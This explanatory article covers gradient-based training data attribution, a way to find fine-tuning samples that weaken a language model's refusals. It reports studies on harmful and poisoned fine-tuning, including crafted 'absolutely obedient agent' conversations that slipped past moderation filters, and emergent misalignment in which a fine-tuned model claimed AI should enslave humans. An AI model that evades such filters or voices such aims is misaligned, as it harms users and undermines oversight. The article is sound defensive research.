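# Finding training samples that conflict with a fine-tuning objective by comparing gradients

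## What it means for a training sample to pull against a target

Fine-tuning trains an existing language model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, usually to fit the model to a task or a style of answer. Some of those examples can weaken behaviour the developer wants to keep, such as refusing dangerous requests, and many of them look harmless to a human reader. Comparing gradients is one way to find them. For each example, the method computes the direction in which training would move the model's weights, then measures how well that direction agrees with the one that would strengthen the behaviour. The method is a form of training data attribution, the study of which training examples account for what a model does. Researchers use gradient comparison to filter a dataset before training and to trace a fault to its source afterwards.

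### Loss, gradient and training step

A language model is a large function with adjustable numbers called weights. Given any text, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). A fine-tuning sample usually consists of a prompt and the answer the model should learn to produce. The loss on the sample is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gives to each token of the answer, added up over those tokens, so a less probable answer has a higher loss. A token with probability 0.5 adds about 0.7 to the loss, and one with probability 0.01 adds about 4.6.

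Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, write fine-tuning on $m$ samples as the search for a change $\Delta\theta$ to the original weights $\theta$ that makes the total loss as small as possible:

$$\min_{\Delta\theta} \sum_{i=1}^{m} -\log p\left(a_i \mid s_i, u_i;\ \theta+\Delta\theta\right)$$

Here $s_i$ is the system prompt (the standing instructions), $u_i$ is the user's message, and $a_i$ is the desired answer. The formula has no term for refusals or for anything else outside the $m$ samples. The model keeps what it did well before fine-tuning only to the extent that the new weights preserve it.

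The gradient of the loss is a list with one number for each weight, which gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight increased a little. As a vector it points in the direction of steepest increase, so training steps the opposite way. For a single sample $z$ and a small step size $\eta$, the step from weights $w_t$ to $w_{t+1}$ is

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\,\nabla \ell(w_t, z).$$

In practice, each training step uses the average gradient of a small batch of samples, which hides what each sample contributed. The per-example gradient, computed for one sample alone, gives that contribution. It has one entry per trainable weight, often billions in total, so computing and storing these gradients efficiently is a research problem in its own right.

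### The target, the angle and the sign

To judge a sample one needs something to judge it against. The target set is a small set of examples that stands for the behaviour one cares about, for instance harmful requests paired with refusals. (Any measure of behaviour will do in its place, provided that one can differentiate it with respect to the weights.) The gradient of the loss on this set is the target gradient. The alignment score of a sample is then the dot product of its per-example gradient $g_z$ with the target gradient $g_T$, or the cosine of the angle between them, which ignores their lengths:

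$$\cos\phi = \frac{g_z \cdot g_T}{\lVert g_z\rVert\,\lVert g_T\rVert}$$

*Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (Yu, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) calls the gradients of two tasks conflicting when the cosine of the angle between them is negative, meaning the angle is greater than 90 degrees. The same definition applies to the gradients of a training sample and a target.

The effect appears even in a model with only two weights. Suppose the target gradient is (2, 1) and the sample's gradient is (−1, 1). Their dot product is −1 and their cosine is about −0.32. A training step of size 0.01 on the sample moves against the sample's gradient, so it adds 0.01 to the first weight and subtracts 0.01 from the second. To a first approximation, the target loss changes by 2 × 0.01 − 1 × 0.01 = +0.01, so the step that makes the model slightly better at the sample also makes it slightly worse at the target.

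A positive score means that training on the sample should lower the target loss, and a negative score means that it should raise it. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) interprets the scores the same way. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020) introduced the neutral names "proponents" for samples that reduce the loss on a test example and "opponents" for those that increase it. Earlier work had called them helpful and harmful. The older names are misleading when the target is undesirable, because a sample that "helps" a model produce unsafe answers should be removed.

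| Target set | Positive score | Negative score |
|---|---|---|
| Desired behaviour, e.g. refusals of harmful requests | Training on the sample strengthens it | Conflict: training on the sample weakens it |
| Undesired behaviour, e.g. unsafe answers | Conflict: training on the sample strengthens it | Training on the sample weakens it |

Both rows are in use. Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, took unsafe answers as their target and removed the 20% of a fine-tuning dataset with the highest scores. Both kinds of target can be put on a single scale by flipping the sign for desired targets, so that a higher score always means a more suspect sample. From here on, "suspicion score" means a score on that scale. A filter that removes the top 20% uses only the order of the scores, so the samples it removes are suspect relative to the rest of the dataset, even if their scores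 are below zero.

A sample can conflict with the target without being defective. Yu and colleagues stress that conflicting gradients do no damage on their own, since following the average gradient across tasks still lowers the combined loss. They expect trouble when conflict coincides with a large difference in gradient length and with strong curvature, meaning that the gradients change quickly along the step. A sample that pulls against refusals can still teach the model something useful, which removing the sample would lose.

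### Why reading the samples is not enough

Since 2023, evidence has grown against relying on a person or a classifier to read the data and remove whatever looks harmful, although this is simpler than comparing gradients. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned two safety-trained chat models on Alpaca, a widely used collection of ordinary instructions and answers. After one pass through the data, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo gave answers with the highest harmfulness rating to 31.8% of harmful test requests, up from 5.5%.

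The effect varies a good deal. In *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) trained six small models on nine language versions of the same 1,000 harmless question-and-answer pairs. After training on the Portuguese version, one of Google's Gemma models complied with four times as many harmful Portuguese requests as before, while the smallest model, from Alibaba's Qwen family, mostly became less compliant, perhaps because its answers got worse overall. The samples meant much the same thing in every language, so their meaning cannot explain the difference.

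Emergent misalignment is a stranger case, in which fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad data leads to broad bad behaviour. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks with insecure code as the answers. On selected questions unrelated to code, the resulting model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, such as asserting that AI should enslave humans, while the original model gave none. Training on the same code had no comparable effect when the user's message asked for insecure code for a purpose such as a class on security.

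So the answer text alone does not determine what a sample teaches. In *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, Giordani (2025) compared the gradients of those two datasets, whose answers are identical, in one layer of a Qwen model. Gradients were often similar within a dataset and often at right angles or opposed between the two. Giordani subtracted the mean gradient before comparing, which tends to push two groups apart. The result is therefore better evidence that the framing changes the gradient than that the raw gradients conflict.

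An expert could at least spot the fault in insecure code. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on wrong answers to questions about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports, with no harmful content. The more the original model favoured the true answer over the one in the training data (their measure of disbelief), the more misaligned the fine-tuned model became. With the most absurd mathematics, more than 60% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. A search for harmful content would miss those training samples, though an answer key would catch them.

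Correct and appropriate data can also make a model misaligned. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) trained four models on advice in which selection by sex is normal, such as advice on breeding livestock, and then asked them about fairness between people. In every model, at least 29% of the answers were misaligned, compared with at most 3.4% before the training. The misalignment stayed close to the subject of the training data and hardly showed on general alignment tests.

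Automatic filters do little better than human readers here. In a second experiment, Villegas-Suarez and colleagues changed one fact at a time, and the safety classifier Llama Guard flagged at most 2.2% of any false-fact dataset. Llama Guard and a second filter did catch most of the samples in openly harmful datasets. An adversary can deliberately write samples that filters miss. Qi and colleagues wrote ten conversations that teach a model to be an "absolutely obedient agent", and no moderation tool they tried flagged any of them. Ten passes of training on these conversations raised the harmfulness rate of GPT-3.5 Turbo from zero to 87.3%.

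A sample's effect on a model depends on the prompt, the answer and the model's current weights. The reason to use a per-example gradient is that it reflects all three, but someone has to name the target behaviour first. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues left gradient attribution out of their comparison because there was no bad behaviour to trace before fine-tuning. A target set of unsafe answers avoids this problem only if the harm that eventually appears resembles the harm in the set.

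### The question behind every score

How would the finished model behave if this sample had been left out? Alignment scores, and the more elaborate scores that build on them, are cheap substitutes for an answer. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) defines the whole field by this question, along with the milder variant in which the sample counts for more or less instead of vanishing. If $\theta_{\text{full}}$ stands for the weights after training on everything and $\theta_{-i}$ for the weights after training on everything except sample $i$, the leave-one-out effect on the target loss $L_T$ is

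$$\Delta_i = L_T(\theta_{-i}) - L_T(\theta_{\text{full}}).$$

A positive value means the target loss is higher without the sample, so the sample was lowering it. The sign therefore matches the alignment score's.

One can measure this effect directly, by training again without the sample, but only on a very small scale. *LoRIF* (2026) reports such a measurement for 50 samples out of 1,024, on GPT2-small, a model tiny by current standards. The effect of one sample is so slight that the random choices of a training run can drown it, and the experiment therefore averaged over 50 random seeds. With one full run and 50 reduced runs per seed, that made 2,550 training runs. Covering all 1,024 samples in the same way would have taken 51,250. The software library *dattri-LLM* (2026) comes with a similar test, which replays one particular training run without a given sequence, and it too covers just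 50 sequences out of 512. (The two tests differ slightly in what they ask: the effect of a sample on average over many possible runs, or its effect in the run that actually took place.)

Reddy and colleagues filtered a dataset of 939,343 samples. Retraining once without each sample, at an hour per run and with no repeats to average out noise, would take about 107 years on a single machine. *DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark for attribution methods, treats such leave-one-out tests as infeasible for all but smaller language models.

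Even an exact leave-one-out effect can miss a sample's importance. Garima and colleagues point out that if a dataset contains a sample twice, removing one copy may change nothing, even though the two together matter a great deal. Fine-tuning datasets contain many near-copies, and a filter removes thousands of samples at once, so the effect of removing a group may not equal the sum of its members' leave-one-out effects.

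### Measures and kinds of evidence

When an experimenter knows which samples are bad, the usual measure of a detection method is the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen bad sample gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen good one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect separation. Precision is the share of flagged samples that are bad, and recall is the share of bad samples that the method flags.

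A detector can have a high AUC but poor precision when bad samples are rare. If 1,000 of a million samples are bad, a cut-off that catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 10% of the good ones will flag 100,700 samples. Only 800 of those are bad, so precision is below 1% even though recall is 80%. Many detection tests use equal numbers of good and bad samples, so they don't reveal this problem.

Attack success rate is the share of harmful test requests that a model answers when it should refuse. It depends on the requests, on whether the tester adds text designed to break the refusal, and on who or what judges the answers. Qi and colleagues count only responses that GPT-4 gave the top mark on a five-point scale, whereas one test by Reddy and colleagues appends an optimised string of characters to each request and uses a dedicated classifier to judge the answers, so rates from different studies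 are not comparable. It also matters whether a paper reports a change in percentage points or as a proportion of the starting rate. Reddy and colleagues measured a fall from 47.7% to 37% on one model, which is 10.7 points, or about 22% of the starting rate.

Several kinds of evidence help evaluate gradient scores. Theory can establish what a score estimates and under which assumptions. Measurements of computing requirements show whether the score is practical to calculate on a real dataset. Ablation studies, which change one ingredient at a time, show how much the ranking depends on choices such as the target set. A detection test shows whether known bad samples rank near the top, but not whether removing them helps. A retraining test checks that by removing or keeping samples according to their scores, training again and measuring the behaviour. Controlled comparisons then show whether removing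 samples at random, or by a simple property of the text such as its length, would have worked as well as using gradients.

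## Theory: what a one-step gradient score estimates

An alignment score estimates how much the target loss would change if the model took one small training step on a given sample alone. Computing it requires only the sample's gradient and the gradient of the target loss. But a filter has to predict the leave-one-out effect, which depends on a whole training run, and most of the theory concerns the gap between the one-step estimate and that effect.

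### From a Taylor expansion to a dot product

Over a short enough distance, a smooth function is nearly a straight line. A first-order Taylor expansion applies this to the target loss $L_T$ around the current weights $w_t$:

$$L_T(w_{t+1}) = L_T(w_t) + g_T \cdot (w_{t+1} - w_t) + O\left(\lVert w_{t+1}-w_t\rVert^2\right)$$

Here $g_T$ is the target gradient at $w_t$, and the last term is an error that shrinks with the square of the step's length. A plain training step on sample $z$ moves the weights by $-\eta\, g_z$. Substituting that for the difference in weights gives

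$$L_T(w_{t+1}) = L_T(w_t) - \eta\, g_T \cdot g_z + O(\eta^2),$$

and moving one term across gives the score:

$$L_T(w_t) - L_T(w_{t+1}) \approx \eta\, g_T \cdot g_z$$

The predicted fall in the target loss is the learning rate (the step size $\eta$) times the dot product. All samples scored at the same step share the learning rate, so it doesn't affect their ranking.

*What is in Your Safe Data?* (He, Xia and Henderson, 2024) uses the same derivation, with harmful requests and compliant answers as the target, to find harmless-looking samples that would make those answers more likely.

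Garima and colleagues checked the linear approximation on a small network that recognises handwritten digits. For 100 test images, they compared the predicted change in loss at individual training steps with the actual change and found a correlation of 0.978. This suggests that the approximation is good over one step, at least in a small network. Each prediction covered a whole batch, so the check did not test single-sample scores.

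### Adding up a training run

Training usually visits a sample several times, and the weights change between visits. TracIn, the method that Garima and colleagues introduced, adds up the one-step predictions over all the steps that used the sample:

$$\text{TracIn}(z) = \sum_{t\,:\,z_t = z} \eta_t\; g_T(w_t) \cdot g_z(w_t)$$

The total fall in the target loss over training is the sum of the changes at each step. If each step uses one sample, each change can be attributed to that sample. The samples' scores would then add up to the total fall if they used the exact changes instead of the linear approximation.

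With batches of $b$ samples, the step follows the average gradient, and each sample receives $1/b$ of its own dot product. This factor is the same for all samples, so it doesn't change the ranking. But scoring samples this way ignores interactions between samples in a batch. In *OptiSelect*, Fan, Abdollahpoorrostam and Jaggi (2026) kept the next term of the expansion, which includes these interactions. This term lowers a sample's score when its step repeats the steps of samples already chosen for the batch, with the overlap weighted by the curvature of the target loss. They could not compute that curvature for a language model, so they replaced it with the identity matrix, which reduces the term to a penalty on similarity between the steps.

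Evaluating the full sum would mean replaying the training run. In practice researchers evaluate it at a handful of checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved along the way:

$$\text{TracInCP}(z) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \eta_i\; g_T(w_{t_i}) \cdot g_z(w_{t_i})$$

The formula approximates the full sum under the assumption that training visits each sample once between checkpoints. Garima and colleagues also interpret it as an estimate of the effect a sample would have had if training had visited it at each checkpoint. Under that interpretation, one can score samples the model has never trained on, as a filter must do before fine-tuning.

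The choice of checkpoints affects the result. Gradients are small near the end of training, so late checkpoints add little, and Garima and colleagues warn that scores from the final model alone could be noisy. They trained a photo classifier on data that included some deliberately wrong labels. The top scores at an early checkpoint included more mislabelled deer and frogs, while those at a later checkpoint included more mislabelled trucks. *Efficient Data Selection at Scale via Influence Distillation* (2025) tracked gradient directions while Meta's Llama 2 7B trained on 10,000 instruction samples. The directions could change considerably in the first steps, then settled quickly. Scores from the model before fine-tuning, like those He and colleagues used, therefore rely on gradients taken just before their directions change fastest.

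### Correcting for the Adam optimizer

So far the training rule has been stochastic gradient descent (SGD), where the step is simply the gradient times the learning rate. Language models usually train with Adam or its close relative AdamW. Adam keeps a running average of past gradients, $m$, and another of their squares, $v$, and divides the first by the square root of the second, separately for each weight. Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *LESS*, replaced the sample's gradient with the step Adam would take on that sample:

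$$\Gamma(z, w_t) = \frac{m_{t+1}}{\sqrt{v_{t+1} + \epsilon}}$$

$$m_{t+1} = \frac{\beta_1 m_t + (1-\beta_1)\, g_z}{1-\beta_1^t}, \qquad v_{t+1} = \frac{\beta_2 v_t + (1-\beta_2)\, g_z^2}{1-\beta_2^t}$$

All operations apply entry by entry. The constants $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ control how slowly the averages discount past values, and $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. The same Taylor argument now predicts a fall of $\eta\, g_T \cdot \Gamma(z, w_t)$. The target gradient keeps its original form, because the model does not train on the target.

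The division can reverse a score's sign. In the earlier two-weight example, the target gradient was (2, 1) and the sample gradient was (−1, 1), so their dot product was −1. Suppose past gradients have typically been four times as large on the first weight as on the second. If we ignore Adam's running average of gradients, its update direction for the sample is then (−0.25, 1), up to a common factor. The dot product becomes +0.5, so the sample helps the target under Adam even though it conflicts with it under SGD.

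The running average $m$ causes a different problem. With the common setting $\beta_1 = 0.9$, nine-tenths of the weight in the numerator of $\Gamma$ falls on gradients from earlier steps, which all candidates share. A score of zero then means that the whole next step, including this shared history, would leave the target loss unchanged, so zero no longer separates samples that help from samples that hurt. For AdamW, Fan and colleagues score only the sample's own gradient, rescaled by a frozen $v$. They also prove that with Lion, an optimizer that keeps only the signs of a similar average, the scores of different samples can become almost identical when past gradients dominate.

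Adam's averages also depend on the samples the model has already seen, which is what the selection is meant to decide. Xia and colleagues get around this circularity with a warm-up run. They train for four passes on a random 5% of the data, save a checkpoint after each pass, and take the averages from that run. The LESS score adds up the results, using the cosine in place of the dot product:

$$\text{Inf}_{\text{Adam}}(z) = \sum_{i=1}^{4} \bar\eta_i \cos\big(g_T(w_i),\ \Gamma(z, w_i)\big)$$

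Here $\bar\eta_i$ is the average learning rate during pass $i$.

In their comparison, the Adam correction improved results modestly. For each of three skill benchmarks, they selected 5% of a pool of instruction data and trained Llama 2 7B on that selection. The average benchmark score was 50.5 with the Adam formula, 49.7 with the SGD formula and 46.0 with random selection. The SGD formula did slightly better than the Adam formula on one of the three benchmarks.

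*How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found a bigger difference when it tested predictions against reruns. The researchers fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter Llama model with AdamW, then left a sample out of one step and repeated the rest of the run. At the lowest of three learning rates, the rank correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.665 for a formula that follows AdamW and 0.330 for one that assumes SGD. Both formulas also account for the later training steps, so the gap doesn't directly measure how much the correction in LESS helps.

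Matching the score to the optimizer does not always give the best selection. Fan and colleagues pretrained models of up to 720 million parameters with Muon, an optimizer that transforms whole weight matrices at a time, but AdamW's rescaling gave better selection scores than Muon's transformation did.

### Dot product or cosine

Dividing a score by the lengths of the two gradients never changes its sign, so a sample that conflicts with the target by one measure also conflicts by the other. The division does change the order of the samples, because it removes the length of each sample's gradient. The resulting score therefore no longer estimates how large a sample's effect would be.

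The derivation favours the dot product over the cosine because a longer gradient means a larger step. Wei, Padhi and colleagues point out that the theory doesn't support normalising the gradients in *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods* (2024). In their experiments, the dot product generally matched the measured effects of further training better than the cosine did.

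The case for the cosine, which ignores the gradient's norm, rests on a side effect of how the loss is computed. Most of these methods average the loss over the tokens of the answer, and the averaged gradient tends to have a smaller norm for longer answers. *In Good GRACEs* (2025) reports that the norm falls roughly as $1/\log T$ for an answer of $T$ tokens, and suggests that long answers contain a larger share of tokens that hardly matter. Xia and colleagues consider another explanation, in which each token's gradient is a common direction plus independent noise, so averaging over more tokens cancels more of the noise. They doubt that the noise is independent, because the tokens of a text depend on one another.

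Whatever the cause, a short answer tends to get an extreme raw score, positive or negative, because it is short. (Summing the loss over tokens would not remove the problem. A $1/\log T$ decline in the average becomes growth of $T/\log T$ in the sum, which would favour long answers.)

The bias toward short samples can be severe. When Xia and colleagues selected by raw dot product, the chosen samples were on average only 11% to 19% as long as randomly chosen ones, depending on the benchmark. Models trained on them did worse than models trained on random samples on two of the three benchmarks. Selection by cosine beat random selection on all three, but it did not remove every difference in length. For MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, the samples it selected were still only 14% as long as random ones, which may be appropriate when the answers are single letters. He and colleagues found the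 same preference for short samples when searching for dangerous data, and they also normalised the gradients.

Xia and colleagues don't regard this preference for short samples as a failure of the one-step formula. A short sample may well lower the target loss most in a single step, but a dataset of short answers can't teach a model to write long ones. They would have preferred to score tokens separately, but that required too much computation.

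*CompassPlay* (2026) directly compares the dot product with the cosine in reinforcement learning, where the score rewards one model for posing useful problems to another. The dot product led on problems unlike the training ones until about step 160 of 200. Over the last quarter of the run, the cosine led by 2.3 points on problems like the training ones and by 3.0 on problems unlike them. The comparison used one pair of runs with a single random seed.

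*Let the Target Select for Itself* (2026) analyses a simplified, linearised model by splitting each candidate's update into a part along the target direction and a sideways part at right angles to it. The dot product depends only on the part along the target, so it does not reflect how far the update moves the weights sideways. The cosine penalises sideways movement but does not depend on the size of the update. Sideways movement has no first-order effect on the target loss, but it can do harm once curvature matters.

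Normalising also doesn't remove the component that all samples' gradients share. *LESSER* (2026) compared the gradients of random training batches of 128 samples, for 20 combinations of model and task, and found a median cosine of 0.81 between batches. Most of that similarity reflects a direction shared by typical training data. The shared direction is much weaker in single samples. If the samples were independent draws with similar statistics, a cosine of 0.81 between batches would correspond to about 0.03 between two individual samples. But a target gradient is usually also an average over several examples, which makes any direction they share more prominent. If it contains the direction shared by the training data, ordinary samples have a positive baseline score, and a sample that is worse for the target than most may still not score below zero.

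Xia and colleagues found that no sample in their pool had a negative score when MMLU was the target. Some did with the other two benchmarks, but they found no pattern when they read those samples. *LESSER* subtracts the average batch gradient before comparing, so its score measures whether a batch is better or worse for the target than a typical batch.

### GradShield's theorem

A one-step score predicts what happens at the moment of training on a sample. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *GradShield*, proved a theorem that connects it to the leave-one-out effect. Their target is a safety score $S$, which rises as the model becomes safer, so the signs differ from those for a loss. They define the harmfulness of a sample $x$ as its leave-one-out effect on safety:

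$$h^*(x) = \mathbb{E}\left[S(\theta_{-x})\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[S(\theta_{\text{full}})\right]$$

The expectation averages over the random choices in training, such as the order of the data. A high value means a harmful sample. According to the theorem,

$$h^*(x) = \eta\; \mathbb{E}\left[\,u(x) \cdot \nabla S\,\right] + O(n\eta^2),$$

where $u(x)$ is the sample's gradient after the optimizer has processed it, and $n$ is the number of training steps. Training subtracts $u(x)$ from the weights. If $u(x)$ points in the direction that raises safety, the step lowers it, and the score is positive. It is already a suspicion score.

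The theorem assumes that $S$ is differentiable with respect to the weights, that the optimizer's updates are bounded, and that the learning rate is small and constant. Hu and colleagues prove it for batches of one sample and a single pass through the data, and state that it extends to other cases.

The proof compares two runs that use the other samples in the same order, with $x$ inserted at a random position in one of them. The runs are identical until the step on $x$, where the Taylor expansion gives a difference in safety of $\eta\, u(x) \cdot \nabla S$, with an error of order $\eta^2$. Each later step uses the same sample in both runs and changes safety by an amount of order $\eta$. Because the weights of the two runs differ only by order $\eta$, these changes differ only by order $\eta^2$. There are up to $n$ such steps, so the total error is of order $n\eta^2$.

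The useful term has size $\eta$ and the error bound has size $n\eta^2$, so the ratio of the error bound to the useful term grows in proportion to $n\eta$. At a fixed learning rate, taking ten times as many steps makes this ratio ten times as large. Halving the learning rate and doubling the number of steps leaves it unchanged. Once the error bound is as large as the useful term, the theorem no longer guarantees even that the score has the right sign.

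In *GradShield*, $n\eta$ is about 0.04 for the main fine-tuning runs (about 410 steps at a learning rate of 0.0001) and about 0.2 for the longer runs. The bound could still be large despite these small values, because it also contains an unstated constant that depends on the size of the gradients and on how sharply they change.

The proof also relies on unlisted assumptions that the gradients vary smoothly with the weights and that later steps do not magnify the small difference between the two runs. It treats an update as a function of the current gradient alone, whereas Adam's running average carries the gradient of $x$ into later steps. That delayed effect is of order $\eta$, as large as the main term, although it pushes in much the same direction. The theorem is best taken as support for gradient scores in short, gentle fine-tuning runs.

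In practice, Hu and colleagues simplify further by computing the score at the initial weights with a single safety prompt. The weights move by at most order $n\eta$ during the run, so using the initial weights adds another error of order $n\eta^2$. The theorem does not establish whether one prompt can represent a whole benchmark.

### What the rest of training does to a step

Deng and colleagues work with a formula that keeps track of the later steps. To first order, leaving sample $z$ out of step $s$ of an SGD run with $N$ steps raises the final target loss by

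$$\eta_s\; g_T(w_N)^\top \left[\prod_{t=s+1}^{N-1} (I - \eta_t H_t)\right] g_z(w_s).$$

$H_t$ is the Hessian of the training loss on the batch at step $t$, which describes the curvature of the loss, and $I$ is the identity matrix. Each factor $I - \eta_t H_t$ describes how one later step alters the change in the weights that the sample caused. Later steps shrink this change quickly in directions where the loss curves steeply upwards, provided the learning rate is small enough. The change persists in flat directions and grows where the loss curves downwards. Setting all the factors to $I$ and using the same weights for both gradients recovers the one-step score.

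This formula is still an approximation. Deng and colleagues found that its error grew with the learning rate and the number of remaining steps, even after they adapted it to AdamW. In small image classifiers, it ranked the samples within a batch almost perfectly when only a few steps remained. In the 64-step Llama experiment, raising the learning rate from 0.0000005 to 0.000006 cut the rank correlation with the actual effects from 0.665 to 0.276, even though $n\eta$ stayed below 0.0004. Some of the error may come from using only a small random subset of the gradient's entries, which they did to save memory, but a tiny $n\eta$ still does not guarantee an accurate score.

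### Influence functions and the missing Hessian

An influence function approaches the leave-one-out question from the other end. It ignores the path of training and asks where the weights would come to rest. Suppose the model has reached a minimum of the total training loss, where the gradients of all the samples sum to zero. Now let sample $z$ count for slightly less, by an amount $\varepsilon$. The gradients no longer balance, and the minimum moves by $\Delta\theta = \varepsilon H^{-1} g_z$, where $H$ is the Hessian of the total training loss. The target loss rises by $\varepsilon$ times

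$$g_T^\top H^{-1} g_z.$$

A positive value means the sample was keeping the target loss down, so the sign has the same meaning as for an alignment score. (Garima and colleagues write the formula with a minus sign, which gives the change in loss when a sample gets more weight.) Multiplying by $H^{-1}$ divides the gradient in each direction by the curvature in that direction. Directions with high curvature count for little because the rest of the data constrains the weights there.

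The derivation assumes that the weights are at a true minimum and that the Hessian $H$ is invertible. Fine-tuning rarely meets either condition, so implementations usually add a damping term and use $(H + \lambda I)^{-1}$. The Hessian has one entry for every pair of weights, which is too many to compute for a language model, so practical versions approximate it. These approximations have had mixed results in controlled tests.

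Wei and colleagues showed how the plain gradient product fits in. They consider someone who has only the finished model and wants to know how sensitive it is to a training sample. Their standard is to train the model a little further, once with the sample and once without it, and compare the results. To approximate this, they expand the total training loss $R$ around the current weights $\theta$ and add a penalty that keeps the change small:

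$$\widehat{\Delta\theta} = \arg\min_{\Delta\theta}\ \nabla R^\top \Delta\theta + \tfrac{1}{2}\Delta\theta^\top H\, \Delta\theta + \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\Delta\theta\rVert^2$$

If one drops the Hessian term, the minimum is at $-\nabla R/\lambda$. Without sample $z$ the total gradient is $\nabla R - g_z$, and the minimum moves to $-(\nabla R - g_z)/\lambda$. The two differ by $g_z/\lambda$, so the effect of leaving the sample out is

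$$\frac{1}{\lambda}\; g_T \cdot g_z.$$

This is the one-step score with $1/\lambda$ in place of the learning rate. Keeping the Hessian term gives the damped influence function, plus a term that most methods neglect, for models that have not reached a minimum. The influence function therefore reduces to the dot product when we ignore curvature or when $\lambda$ is large enough to make it negligible.

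*Knowledge Adaptation as Posterior Correction* (2025) derives the same relation differently. It splits the change from removing a sample into a contribution from that sample's own gradient and a correction for the response of the remaining samples. TracIn omits the correction, and influence functions estimate it with a second-order Taylor expansion.

Wei and colleagues then measured the effects of further training on several small models, the largest being BERT, an early language model. The dot product matched those effects best at the start, and the match weakened as training went on, as one would expect of a score that describes the next few steps. Influence functions held up better over time but never reached the dot product's best agreement. Agreement was much lower throughout for the image and text models than for models of tabular data.

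### A worked example

Two weights are enough to show how far these estimates can diverge. Let the target loss be $\frac{1}{2}(a^2 + 10b^2)$ and the current weights $a = 1$, $b = 1$. The target gradient is then (1, 10), and the loss is ten times as steeply curved in $b$ as in $a$. Because this loss is exactly quadratic, a step of size $\eta$ on a sample with gradient $g$ changes it by exactly

$$-\eta\; g_T \cdot g + \tfrac{1}{2}\eta^2\, g^\top H g, \qquad H = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 10 \end{pmatrix}.$$

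The first term is the one-step prediction, and the second is what it leaves out. The last row of the table gives the influence function $g_T^\top H^{-1} g$, assuming the training loss has the same curvature as the target loss.

| | Sample A | Sample B |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (2, −0.1) | (3, −0.5) |
| One-step score (dot product) | +1 | −2 |
| Cosine with the target gradient | +0.05 | −0.07 |
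| Change in target loss after a step of 0.1 | −0.0795 | +0.2575 |
| Change in target loss after a step of 0.5 | +0.0125 | +2.4375 |
| Curvature-corrected score | +1.9 | +2.5 |

Sample A has a positive score, and a small step on it lowers the target loss, though by about a fifth less than the predicted 0.1. The exact change for A is $-\eta + 2.05\eta^2$, which is positive for steps above about 0.49, so a step of 0.5 raises the target loss. Nearly all of the second term comes from the 2 in A's gradient. The step of 0.5 moves $a$ from 1 to 0, where the target loss is at its minimum in that direction and the slope that gave A its positive score has fallen to zero. The same step also moves $b$ slightly in the wrong direction.

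Sample B is more troubling because its curvature-corrected score is positive and higher than A's, even though a step on B raises the target loss at every step size. A filter that removes the lower-scoring sample would remove B if it used one-step scores, but A if it used corrected scores.

The two scores for B disagree because they refer to different moments. Suppose the training loss is $\frac{1}{2}((a-1)^2 + 10(b-1)^2)$, which has its minimum at the current weights. A step on B lowers $a$, which is good for the target, and raises $b$, which is bad. Further training on the rest of the data pulls both weights back towards 1, but $b$ returns much faster. At a learning rate of 0.01, each further step preserves 99% of the displacement in $a$ and only 90% of that in $b$. After $k$ further steps the surviving score is

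$$3 \times 0.99^k - 5 \times 0.9^k.$$

This starts at −2, reaches about −0.1 after five steps and is positive after six, when $n\eta$ is only 0.06. If training uses B at every step, what remains of each step's effect adds up. Over a long run the sum is $\eta\sum_k (I-\eta H)^k = H^{-1}$ applied to B's gradient, which gives exactly the corrected score of +2.5. So here the influence function is the long-run sum of one-step effects, each reduced by later training on the rest of the data.

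This correction depends on the curvature of the training loss, which may differ from the target's. If the training loss had curvature 10 in $a$ and 1 in $b$, the corrected scores would be −0.8 for A and −4.7 for B. B would then conflict more strongly than under the one-step score, and A would become a conflict too.

The sign of a one-step score is thus good evidence of a sample's effect in a small step taken now, but much weaker evidence of its effect on a finished model. The sign is more reliable when the sample's gradient is strongly aligned with the target gradient or strongly opposed to it. Both samples in the example have gradients almost at right angles to the target gradient, so small corrections are enough to reverse the signs of their scores. A sample whose gradient points exactly opposite to the target's keeps its negative score under any curvature that is positive in all directions.

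Between these extremes, a tenfold range of curvature can turn a gradient by up to about 55 degrees, so a cosine is certain to stay negative only if it is below about −0.82. Few training samples are likely to oppose a target that strongly, and the curvature of a real network usually varies far more than tenfold. A weakly negative score alone is therefore a poor reason to remove a sample, particularly before a long fine-tuning run.

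## Cost measurements: making per-sample gradients affordable

For a model with seven billion weights, the gradient of a single sample takes up 14 gigabytes at two bytes per number, as much as the model itself. Storing the gradients of a million samples would take 14 petabytes, and a score that sums over four checkpoints would need four times that.

Scoring samples also requires computing their gradients. *DATE-LM* counts about two arithmetic operations per weight and token for the forward pass, which computes the loss, and four for the backward pass, which computes the gradient. Training uses the same six operations, so scoring every sample once takes roughly as much computation as training on the whole dataset once. Filtering can easily take more computation than training on the samples it selects. In one *DATE-LM* experiment, scoring a million texts took about 10 hours on eight GPUs, and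 training on the 100,000 selected texts took 1.5 hours.

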